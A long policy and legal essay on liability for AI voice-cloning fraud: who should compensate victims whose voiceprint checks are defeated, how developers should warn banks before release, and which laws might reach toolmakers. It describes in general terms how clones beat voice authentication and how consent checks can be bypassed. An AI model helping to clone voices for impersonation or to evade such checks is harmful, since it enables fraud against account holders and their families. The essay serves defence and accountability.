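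Banks also knew about voice cloning, and many kept their voice checks. Altman called this "a crazy thing to still be doing". But one party's carelessness does not excuse another's. If one driver runs a red light and hits another who is speeding, an injured passenger can fairly blame both. Ruth is like the passenger because she chose neither the cloning tool nor the check.

Her bank has a weaker complaint. If it refunds her and then asks the developer for the money, the developer can reasonably answer that the bank kept a check it knew to be weak, and that answer gets stronger every year. Even so, the developer could not assume that banks would stop using voice checks, since HSBC kept enrolling customers for years after the BBC fooled its system.

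### The check was always going to fail

Even a blameless party may have a duty to help if it is best able to do so. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a philosophy blog post, discusses Miller's example of choosing who should rescue someone from drowning. The strongest swimmer may be frightened, so the rescue would be a greater burden on him than on a slightly weaker swimmer. Miller concludes that "capacity" mixes how effective someone would be with how much of a burden helping would be. The post argues instead that a bystander whose work clothes would be ruined is just as capable of saving a child as one in a swimsuit.

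If responsibility depends only on who can act effectively, different parties should have different jobs. A developer can require consent before its software clones a voice, and it knows what its newest model can do before anyone else does. But even a rich developer can't install a new check at a bank, so that job would fall to the bank.

Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, gives capacity more weight than Miller does. Dzah argues that if a state that committed an injustice cannot repair it, the duty can pass to other states that can. A fraudster who has spent the money is in a similar position to the first state. But an oil company could also afford to refund Ruth, and hardly anyone thinks it should. Capacity gives no reason to choose an AI developer over other rich companies unless combined with one of the other grounds.

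Developers could also say that there is nothing to repair. A check that relies on a task machines can't do works only until they can do it, as the inventors of the CAPTCHA acknowledged in 2003. On this view, a bank that relies on such a check should budget for its replacement.

There is good reason to limit what a developer owes for defeating a check that would soon have failed anyway. If a voice check would have failed within two years, a developer that defeats it today has caused at most two years of extra losses, and the bank would have had to pay for a replacement regardless. But customers still need to prove who they are after the check fails. Miller, in a passage that Brooks quotes, holds that what matters is whether it is morally unacceptable to leave people in their current condition. The customers also did not choose a temporary check, and most had no way to know it was temporary.

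### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed avoid the question of blame and say that one aim of accident law is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This suggests placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because a party that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

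Suppose criminals with cloned voices will take $120 million from accounts protected by voiceprints. A developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that checks whether the speaker has consented, which would stop 30% of the fraud. The banks could spend $60 million to replace voiceprints, which would stop 90%. If both act, assume the safeguard stops 30% of the remaining fraud.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining fraud | Total cost | Gain over doing nothing |
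| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $120m | $120m | – |
| Developer only | $5m | $84m | $89m | $31m |
| Banks only | $60m | $12m | $72m | $48m |
| Both | $65m | $8.4m | $73.4m | $46.6m |

Which party is the "cheapest avoider" depends on how you measure cheapness. The developer's safeguard prevents $7.20 of fraud for each dollar spent, while replacing voiceprints prevents only $1.80. Yet the total cost is lowest when the banks act alone. Once they have replaced voiceprints, the safeguard costs $5 million and saves only $3.6 million. But even if the developer has already added the safeguard, replacing voiceprints still saves $75.6 million for $60 million, so the banks can't use the developer's efforts as a reason to do nothing.

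Now suppose that criminals can download open-weight tools without the safeguard, so the safeguard stops only 5% of the fraud. It saves $6 million if the banks do nothing, which barely covers its cost, and only $600,000 if they have replaced voiceprints. The replacement objection is strongest here, because criminals' access to other tools makes the safeguard less useful.

#### What the totals leave out

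The totals would be the same whoever paid. But, as with delays on payments, the banks have a financial reason to spend the $60 million only if they bear most of the fraud losses. The developer bears none of those losses, so it has no direct financial reason to spend even $5 million.

In theory, the banks could pay the developer to add the safeguard. But if 30 banks shared the $36 million saving equally, each would gain only $1.2 million, so none would pay the $5 million alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed count the difficulty of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of negotiating. These costs are one reason the law may have to assign the loss to someone.

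The example also leaves out the time the banks need to replace voiceprints. Suppose the $120 million is spread evenly over three years and the replacement takes the first year. The banks would lose $40 million in that year and $4 million in each of the next two, for a total of $48 million. The safeguard would save 30% of that, or $14.4 million, so it would be well worth $5 million even though the banks are already acting.

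A consent safeguard could also help outside banking. It might stop a criminal from cloning a son's voice to call his mother, which replacing a bank's voiceprints would not do. If it prevented $1.4 million of such fraud, it would cover its cost even after all the banks had stopped using voiceprints. But the safeguard would be less valuable if it shut out patients, and a new bank check could shut out customers who can't use an app.

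A dollar also counts the same in the table no matter who loses it, though losing $20,000 would hurt Ruth far more than it would hurt a large bank. Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as a separate reason for choosing one rule over another. A society could decide to protect Ruth even if that raised the total cost slightly.

In practice, nobody would know the 30% or the 90% in advance, and a single release could change either. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, which summarises the work of the economist Mario Rizzo, gives technological change as one reason courts can't reliably identify the cheaper avoider. Rizzo preferred to hold people liable for damage they cause whether or not they acted reasonably. A court would then not have to do the arithmetic, but it would still have to decide whether the developer or the criminal had caused the damage.

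When it is unclear who could avoid a harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed advise placing the cost on whoever can most easily persuade or pay the cheapest avoider to act. For replacing a voice check, this party is probably the bank, which already has a contract with the check vendor.

### Three kinds of developer

The five grounds do not apply equally to all AI developers. A frontier lab trains the most capable general-purpose models. A voice-cloning company sells copies of particular voices. An open-weight publisher releases a model's files for anyone to download.

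| Ground | Frontier lab | Voice-cloning company | Open-weight publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution | Often indirect, unless its product clones voices or names writers | Direct | Direct if the model clones voices, and it continues after the publisher stops |
| Profit | Large revenue, probably little of it from defeating checks | Much of its revenue may come from cloning | Often nothing from downloads |
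| Foresight | Can test a model for misuse before release | Knows that users will copy real people | Knows that it can't recall the files |
| Capacity | Has money and expertise, and controls its own service | Can ask for consent and close accounts | Little after release |
| Cheapest avoidance | Strong where rivals can't do the same thing | Strong for a consent check | Only through what it releases, and when |

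The case is usually strongest against a voice-cloning company that doesn't check whether people have consented to having their voices cloned. It sells the capability the criminal needs, and a check at the point of sale is a modest precaution. The company could fairly complain if it had to add the check while competitors didn't, because it would be paying for a safeguard that criminals could easily avoid. A rule that applied to all of them would address part of that complaint.

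A frontier lab's duty depends largely on the product. A lab that keeps its voice generator private has contributed little to voice fraud, though it may still be well placed to help. There is a stronger case that a lab owes something if its chatbot can name anonymous writers, because those writers have no bank or vendor to replace their protection and criminals can't yet get the same result from an open-weight model. Some companies also have more than one role. Microsoft, for example, may have duties as a vendor of voice checks even where its duties as a developer are weak.

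An open-weight publisher may be a graduate student or one of the world's largest companies, and only the company could afford to compensate anyone. But either can weaken other people's safeguards. In the example where banks do nothing, if a single release cuts the safeguard's effect from 30% to 5%, the fraud it prevents falls from $36 million to $6 million. The publisher would be responsible for much of that $30 million difference even if it earned nothing.

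Publishing the files has benefits too. A patient can run the model on her own computer without a subscription, and researchers can use it to test whether a bank's check still works. One more cloning model may do little extra harm if several equally good ones are already available. If there are none, the publisher has to weigh these benefits against the fraud before it releases the files, because it can't add a consent check to copies people have already downloaded.

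## Do developers owe a warning before release?

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its publisher can do little to protect anyone from it, so any precaution has to come before release. The easiest precaution is to warn relying parties, such as banks. A warning period is the time between telling them about a coming capability and making it widely available. Even a developer that owes no compensation might owe a warning, because it knows what its newest model can do before any bank does.

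A duty to warn people is different from a duty to delay release until they have acted. A developer can test its tool against a few checks and publish the results at modest cost. Delaying release means losing sales and keeping a useful product from people such as the patient who is losing her speech. A duty to delay therefore needs a stronger argument, and it depends heavily on what other companies have already released.

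### What a bank needs to know

A bank needs to know which check a new voice-copying tool threatens, how often the tool beats it, when the tool goes on sale, who else knows about it, and what to do in the meantime. It can do very little if it is told only that AI can copy voices.

Suppose a developer writes to banks, regulators and vendors of voice checks in January to say it plans to sell a voice-cloning tool from 1 October. It has tested 500 clones, each made from 15 seconds of speech, against three commercial voice checks over a phone line, and 60% passed. Vendors can use the tool from February to run their own tests. Until a bank has a better check, it shouldn't let a voice match alone reset a password or release money.

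The pass rate is probably the most useful part of this letter. If only 2% of the voice clones had passed, a bank could reasonably keep the check and lock an account after three failures. A vague warning can do harm because it may lead a bank to drop a working voice check and go back to asking for a mother's maiden name.

### How security researchers disclose flaws

Security researchers give warnings through a process called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor, which confirms it and writes a patch. The finder then publishes the details, usually after a fixed deadline, because a vendor with no deadline may not fix the flaw.

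Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If the vendor patches in time, the team waits another 30 days while users install the patch. In 2025 it also began announcing its reports within about a week of making them, without describing the flaws. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists.

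The routine works best when one vendor can repair the flaw for everybody, though it can also work with a few vendors. In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre, a weakness in the design of most modern processors, and the public learned of it in January 2018. Like voice cloning, Spectre affected a whole class of products. But a few companies could send workarounds to most of the world's computers, whereas to counter voice cloning each bank has to choose and buy a new identity check and enrol its own customers.

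A developer could have warned much of the voice-check market through one company, Nuance, which once dominated it. But Nuance had no patch to offer and would have had to advise its customers to stop relying on its product.

If nobody else has a comparable tool, a developer can choose when criminals get access to it. This is an advantage over someone who finds a security flaw, who can't know when criminals will discover it too.

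### Voice Engine

OpenAI's handling of its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, comes closest to a real test of this question. The company developed the model in late 2022 and began showing it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). That autumn it used the model for ChatGPT's voice mode and for six preset voices, all based on professional actors.

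OpenAI planned to let 100 developers create custom voices from 7 March 2024 and had already set prices, but it called off the launch, as BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) reports. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described a model that could imitate a speaker from one 15-second recording. OpenAI said it would not release the model widely for now, and urged "phasing out voice based authentication as a security measure" for bank accounts.

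The warning named the right check and told banks what to stop doing, but it did not give a pass rate against any bank's system or suggest a deadline or a replacement. OpenAI said it was consulting people in government, media, entertainment, education and civil society "and beyond", but did not name banks. It did not mention Nuance either, though Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, owned Nuance.

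The warning also came late. *ClonEval* (2025), a benchmark for voice-cloning models, dates two early research systems that could copy arbitrary voices, VALL-E and Voicebox, to 2023. Fortune (2024) noted that start-ups were already selling the technology when OpenAI announced its preview. Thirteen months before that announcement, a reporter had used a free voice clone from one of them, ElevenLabs, to get into his Lloyds account.

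A bank's real notice runs from the warning until criminals can get the capability from anyone. If *W* is the date of the warning, *R* the date of the developer's own release and *O* the date on which somebody else offers an equivalent, then

notice = min(*R*, *O*) − *W*.

OpenAI did not widen access to its cloning tool until December 2025, 21 months after the warning. But ElevenLabs' tool was available by February 2023, about thirteen months before the warning, so banks had no advance notice. Even if OpenAI had told every bank as soon as it had a working model, they would have had at most four months before ElevenLabs' tool was available.

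Any company that waited until it had a finished product would have warned banks too late. An early enough warning would have had to rest on a forecast, like the one Lyrebird's co-founder made in 2017. That forecast gave almost six years' notice, but it is hard for a bank to budget for a threat that nobody can yet test.

### OpenAI's present rules

OpenAI now sells voice cloning as Custom Voices, the same name it used for the launch it abandoned in 2024. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but only for "eligible customers", who must go through the company's sales staff. In September 2026 custom voices became available with a new live conversation model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. In October OpenAI's documentation still restricted cloning from recordings to eligible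 customers and allowed each organisation at most 20 such voices. The company has therefore kept its tool from the general public for at least two and a half years since the warning.

The speaker must also record a set sentence consenting to the clone, and the voice in that recording must match the voice in the sample. This is roughly the kind of voice check OpenAI told banks to abandon. OpenAI publishes the sentence, so a criminal could use another company's model to generate it in the victim's voice. The check is still worth having, because someone who already has a good clone has little reason to make another.

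Google takes a similar approach. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's model copies a voice from 30 seconds of audio once the system has matched the speaker to a spoken consent recording. OpenAI's restraint evidently did not stop some smaller competitors from asking for much less. IT Brew (2025) reports that a Consumer Reports investigation, published a year after OpenAI's warning, found that four of six cloning services required only a ticked box or a similar declaration.

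### Did the banks listen?

On 22 July 2025 Sam Altman repeated the warning at the Federal Reserve conference in Washington, to a much more useful audience that Lichtenberg describes as hundreds of regulators and banking executives. Altman said it terrified him that some financial institutions would still move a lot of money based on a voiceprint. He said that "AI has fully defeated that."

Reporters disagreed about how many identity checks Altman thought AI had defeated. In Axios' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI "fraud crisis" targeting consumer accounts*, his claim covers most of the ways people prove who they are. A bank warned about voiceprints could start replacing them, but it would not know where to begin if the warning covered nearly everything. Altman also co-founded the company behind World, which identifies people by scanning their irises, so he had a business interest in making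 older checks look weak.

"Fully defeated" was an exaggeration even for voice, since many of the clones failed in tests by Hong and colleagues. But enough passed to be a serious problem for any bank, so a bank that believed the claim would not have been badly misled.

It is hard to find a bank that changed its practices because of either warning. A week after Altman spoke, American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reported that banks were rethinking how far they could rely on biometrics. NIST banned voice comparison for federal sign-ins nine days after the speech, too soon for the speech to have been the cause. In March 2026, *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026) still described voice authentication as widely deployed in finance and public services. In August 2026, the Irish bank AIB was still inviting callers to enrol by repeating "My Voice is my Password"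 (*What is Voice ID?*).

Some banks may have reduced what a caller can do after a voice match, and they would have had little reason to announce it. But Microsoft began selling voice biometrics again in 2026, which suggests there was still demand.

Banks had a plausible reason to do nothing. Lloyds and Santander said they had not seen cloned voices used for fraud against their voice checks, and HSBC could cite £249 million in protected money. A fraud manager requesting a budget to replace a voice check needs a figure to weigh against that £249 million, and OpenAI did not supply one. OpenAI also could not order a bank to act. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who was interviewing Altman on stage, could have asked the banks she supervises for a plan. She said that working together "might be something we can think about".

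### GPT-2 and Project Glasswing

OpenAI had tried a slower release before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and published only a small version because it feared fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after sharing it with a few universities that were studying misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy in August, which they built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

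OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been small from the start, or nine months of publicity may have made people more careful. Nobody had a clear task during the delay, because OpenAI had not identified a particular check that its model would defeat.

In early April 2026, Anthropic's early access programme, Project Glasswing, gave roughly 50 partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services among the partners and reports that, by 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June the company said it was admitting about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The original partners therefore had a lead of about eight weeks over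 the next group.

That is a far better result than OpenAI got with Voice Engine, but the flaws still have to be fixed. Anthropic says the work is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what the model finds.

Early access to a voice-cloning tool would help a bank less. Mythos Preview could search for flaws and help with the defence, but a cloning tool would only let the bank measure how weak its check is. The bank might learn that in an afternoon and then need a year to replace the check. A conference that promises its reviewers anonymity would be even worse off. It could learn which of its reviewers a model can name, but it could not take back reviews it had already sent out.

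### Adaptation buffers and the 30-day framework

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed in 2025 that governments plan around an "adaptation buffer", the delay between the best models gaining a capability and anyone being able to get a model that has it. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once a capability exists, matching it gets much cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

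Toner concludes that trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever would be intrusive and futile. She would use the buffer to prepare, and lengthen it by delaying open releases somewhat and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She admits that the buffer could be too short, for example if someone found a way to make models already in circulation much more capable.

Her examples are hacking and biological weapons. The idea fits some identity checks better than others. There was hardly any buffer for voice cloning because it never needed a frontier model, and OpenAI itself remarked on how small Voice Engine was. There is a larger buffer for identifying anonymous writers, since Claude Fable 5.2 was far better at it than the open-weight model in the same test.

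*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal, that society should reduce the harm a capability does at a given level of spread by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For voice-cloning fraud, a consent check would help to avoid it, a call back to the customer's known number would defend against it, and a refund would remedy it. The paper's main examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI systems. It does not set a notice period, so a bank that adopted the framework might still not know when to start.

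A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The framework may be less voluntary in practice, since on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until 1 July.

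Officials have not disclosed whether they test these models against identity checks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Even if officials do test them, the access goes to the government, and someone there would have to tell the banks. The Treasury's 2024 alert about deepfakes is a reasonable example of such a warning. But a framework for top models would probably not cover a small cloning model.

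### Would a warning help the wrong people?

A warning could tip off criminals. If nobody has used a capability yet, the developer should probably tell vendors and regulators some weeks before the public, and leave out the settings that made the attack work. It can still tell them how often the attack passed the check. Secrecy has limits, because a message sent to thousands of banks will leak. It also shuts out customers, who could otherwise ask their bank to switch off their voiceprint. For voice cloning, the worry about tipping off criminals is out of date, because reporters have been publishing their methods since 2023.

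Critics also suspect that these warnings are advertisements. Calling a product too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, likens Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's publicity for GPT-2. Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release* pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI had also described its video generator, Sora, as powerful enough to transform the world.

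A warning can flatter the company that issues it and still be true. One way to judge it is to ask what the company gave up and whether outsiders can check its claims. OpenAI gave up a launch with 100 developers waiting and a price list ready. Software makers can examine the flaws that Glasswing partners report. But OpenAI gave up nothing for Altman's speech, which contained no figures that a bank could test.

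Early access also tends to favour large firms. Giving Apple and Amazon a head start makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly. But if ten big banks hear privately that their voice checks are about to fail, and 200 small credit unions do not, criminals will soon be phoning the credit unions. Small lenders usually buy their checks from a vendor, so a developer can reach many of them by warning the vendor. The developer should also tell the regulator, in case the vendor plays down the problem.

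Compulsory delays could favour large developers in the same way. A frontier lab can rely on income from its other products while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is a cloning tool might run out of money.

### When anyone can download an equivalent

The hardest objection for voice is that open-weight models have caught up. In January, the Qwen Team released a model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). In November, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released one that runs on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026).

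Clark and colleagues compared the model with closed commercial systems in four languages. On recordings made in everyday conditions, its clones were the most similar to the original speakers. Across the full set of 55 tests, the clones scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity to a sample of the speaker's voice, while genuine second recordings of the same people scored 73.8. The researchers had trained the model partly to raise this score, so it overstates the clones' similarity. Still, a bank that relied on a similar score could rate a clone as a closer match than the customer's real voice.

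Some developers of voice-cloning models describe the risks. The ethics statement in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) mentions attempts to fool speaker-verification systems. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) urges people who build on its model to consider watermarks, consent checks and limits on use. But its developers released the model along with that advice, and a bank that learns of a risk on release day has had no advance warning.

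Once an equivalent tool is available, making another developer delay its release achieves little. That developer may still have useful information to share, however. If it has measured how often its cloned voices pass commercial voice checks, that figure is useful to a bank whichever tool criminals choose.

### How much notice would be enough?

Amazon gave existing customers a year's notice that it was closing its Connect Voice ID service, which gives a rough idea of how long a bank needs to move off a voice check. A bank may need longer, because some of Amazon's customers could move their voiceprints to another vendor, whereas a bank that wants a different kind of check must enrol everyone again. American shops had about four years to prepare for chip cards, and browser makers gave websites about three years to drop SHA-1.

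| Example | Notice |
| --- | --- |
| US framework | Up to 30 days, to the government only |
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Project Glasswing | About eight weeks before the second group joined |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a prompt patch |
| GPT-2 | Nine months from announcement to full release |
| Amazon Connect Voice ID | One year |
| Chip cards in American shops | About four years |

The shorter notice periods were meant to give a vendor time to patch software or a government time to inspect a model, and they are too short for replacing an identity check. But thirty days is long enough for a bank to change its own rules. It could tell its staff that a voice match is no longer enough to reset a password, and have them call the customer back on a number already on file.

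In the earlier example, fraud with cloned voices costs the banks' customers $40 million a year, and a replacement that takes a year to install stops 90% of it. Each month of notice would then save about $3 million, provided the banks start work at once, and a full year would save $36 million. If the developer would have earned $500,000 a month from the tool, waiting a year costs it $6 million. The wait seems worthwhile for society, even after some allowance for the patients who have to wait for the tool.

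Now suppose somebody publishes an equivalent open-weight model after two months. By then the wait has saved $6 million, but the remaining ten months would cost the developer $5 million and save almost nothing. A fair rule would let the developer release its tool at that point, so the banks can't be promised a full year at the start.

The duty to wait is therefore strongest where one lab is well ahead, as with identifying anonymous writers. Before releasing a model that is much better at this than the previous one, a lab could give conferences and online forums several months' notice and tell them the success rate it had measured. The conferences and forums could then stop promising anonymity they can't deliver, and pseudonymous writers could decide what they were still willing to post.

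## Can developers be made to pay?

A warning doesn't help a customer who has already lost her money. In the earlier example, Ruth sent $20,000 to a criminal who had cloned her son's voice, and under American law her bank probably doesn't have to refund her. She can't recover the money from the criminal either. The company that sold him the cloning tool has an office and perhaps insurance, so her lawyer would consider suing it next.

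The obvious claim is negligence. Ruth would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. She would also have to show that the criminal used this company's tool.

### Losing money is not like breaking a leg

A careless lorry driver who hits a bridge and closes it for a week must pay the pedestrian whose leg he broke and the owner of the car he crushed, but he usually owes nothing to the baker across the river who lost a week's customers. Lawyers call the baker's loss pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to her property. American and English courts generally refuse to compensate it in negligence.

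Courts mainly worry that the claims would never end. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless accountants, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A voice-cloning company has more possible claimants than a lorry driver, because anyone with a telephone could be a victim.

Ruth's $20,000 is almost certainly pure economic loss, since the criminal damaged nothing she owned. Courts make exceptions to the rule against recovering such losses in negligence, such as when a client relies on a professional's advice, but Ruth never dealt with the cloning company. The rule wouldn't stop her from suing over a lie, but the criminal told that lie, not the company.

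Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took care, but it has a similar limit, since it normally covers only injuries and damage to other property. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's death. That ruling helps claimants argue that an AI system can be a product, but it doesn't help someone who has lost only money.

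Courts are also reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, as New York's highest court was when it ruled for the gun makers in *Hamilton*. English courts have been cautious about holding even banks liable. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, cite a 2025 ruling on a bank that had been alerted to fraudsters using one of its accounts. The court accepted that the bank might foresee harm to strangers, but held that its relationship with them was not close enough to create a duty. A developer that has never heard of the fraudster is even further removed from the victims.

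### What would a careful company have done?

Ruth would find it easier to show that the company was careless. The best evidence is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test published by the American non-profit Consumer Reports in March 2025. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked for little more than a ticked box, according to IT Brew. Descript and Resemble AI tried to confirm consent. Descript required a recorded statement, though the testers thought this was easy to get round.

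The test was small and relied partly on the companies' own statements, and some companies didn't reply, as Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out. The test is also more than a year and a half old, so the companies may have changed their checks.

Comparing companies' safeguards would help in court, because a company can hardly argue that a consent check is impractical if a competitor already has one. Showing that most of the industry has no such check is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though carrying one was not yet customary.

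The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later gave a formula for deciding which precautions a careful person takes. A precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose criminals use one clone in 5,000 to steal $20,000, an expected loss of $4 per clone. A consent check that prevents 10% of these thefts saves 40 cents per clone, so a company that can add one for 20 cents per clone should do so. But if nine in ten of the criminals it stops go to another service, the saving falls to four cents and the formula no longer requires the check. A court might well reject this argument for leaving out the check, because every company in the market could make it.

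Consumer Reports recommended watermarks and a unique audio consent statement, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). If the statement is different each time, a criminal can't rely on an old recording of the victim. A watermark would not have helped Ruth during the call unless her phone or her phone company was checking for it.

A badly designed check can itself create legal trouble. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the service asks users to read a script aloud but doesn't check that they did, and that users can skip this step by uploading a file. Testers got cloned voices to recite a plea from a grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. The complaint argues that presenting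 such a check as a real protection deceives the public. A regulator would still have to investigate these allegations.

### From the tool to the loss

The criminal's decision to commit fraud does not necessarily free the company from liability. American courts generally hold that a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk can't put all the blame on the burglar. Similarly, a company that should have checked for consent because users might impersonate people can't easily argue that an impersonation was unforeseeable.

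Ruth would still have to show that a check would have stopped this criminal. If he could have beaten it by playing a recording of her son, or by generating the consent sentence with another tool, the lack of a check made no difference.

She may also be unable to prove which tool he used. Investigators have sometimes identified the tool from a recording. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in a fake Joe Biden voice, and the security company Pindrop traced it to ElevenLabs' software within about a week. But probably nobody recorded Ruth's call.

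Even when there is a recording, the result depends on its quality. Suppose criminals make a quarter of their voice clones with one company's tool. A forensic program correctly identifies 80% of the clips made with that tool, but also wrongly attributes to it 5% of the clips made with other tools. If the program names the company's tool, the probability that it is right is about 84%. That would satisfy a civil court, where a claimant has to show that her version is more likely than not. If a poor phone line changes those rates to 50% and 20%, the probability falls to about 45% and Ruth loses.

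In 1980 California's highest court dealt with a similar problem in a case brought by women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. This was reasonably fair because DES pills were made to the same formula, but applying the rule to cloning tools would penalise the careful companies.

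All this makes the claim a poor investment. If Ruth had an independent 60% chance at each of the five stages, she would win about 8% of the time. Her claim would be worth around $1,600 before she paid her lawyer.

### When the bank sues

Suppose instead that the criminal cloned Ruth's own voice and fooled her bank, which then refunded her. The bank is a stronger claimant in some ways, because it has a recording of the call and can pay for an expert. If it has a hundred similar losses, it also has $2 million at stake.

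But the bank's loss is also purely financial, and American courts have disagreed about whether banks can sue for negligence over such losses. After thieves stole card data from the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, Sovereign Bank sued for the cost of refunds and replacement cards. In 2008 the Third Circuit rejected its negligence claim because the loss was purely financial. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, applying New Jersey law, let several banks pursue a similar claim against Heartland, a payment processor, because Heartland could foresee which banks its carelessness would hurt. A bank with a voiceprint system might argue that it, too, belongs to a limited and foreseeable group. The insurers suing Kia and Hyundai face less difficulty on this point because a stolen car is property.

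The bank would also have to explain why it was still using a voice check. Most American states reduce a claimant's damages by its share of the fault, and many give nothing to a claimant who was mostly to blame. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the bank, the bank would recover $8,000 of Ruth's $20,000 in some states and nothing in others.

### Europe's revised product rules

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) looks more promising at first. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). It covers software, including software used online. A claimant has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party, such as a criminal using the software, also contributed to the damage.

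Article 6 of the directive limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under the directive's introductory text, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. Lui and Miglionico therefore go too far when they conclude that producers of deepfake software would fall under the directive and "can be accountable to any victims' losses". They later acknowledge that the regime has limits where the harm is financial.

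Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A mother who develops a trauma disorder after hearing what sounded like her son screaming could therefore claim for the illness and the cost of treating it, if she could prove that the tool was defective. She still couldn't recover the $20,000, because she sent it before she became ill and the illness didn't cause the loss. A bank can't claim for its own losses, since the directive compensates only natural persons.

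Developers of open-weight models may escape liability altogether. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains that the directive excludes free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. A student who publishes a cloning model as a hobby is probably exempt, but a company that builds a paid app on the model is responsible for the app. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other products.

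A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over carelessness under national law. It would have given some of them access to a developer's records and let courts presume that the developer's fault led to the AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) discussed the consequences by March. The directive would have only partly helped Ruth, because she would still have had to prove that the cloned voice led her to pay.

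European claimants therefore depend on national law, which varies. French law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss. German law mostly bars recovery unless the defendant intended the harm or broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. A German victim might argue that the AI Act's duty to mark synthetic audio is such a law, though the duty is meant to inform the public rather than to prevent financial loss. The marks could also help as evidence, but the Act requires them to show only that the audio is artificial, not who made it, and a phone line may damage them.

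### American statutes and bills

American legislators have proposed several ways to reach toolmakers.

| Measure | When is a toolmaker liable? | Who can act? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | The tool's main purpose is copying people without permission | Mainly the person copied | In force since July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | Similar | Mainly the person copied | Reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 |
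| FTC "means and instrumentalities" rule | It knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use the tool for impersonation fraud | The FTC | Shelved in December 2024 |
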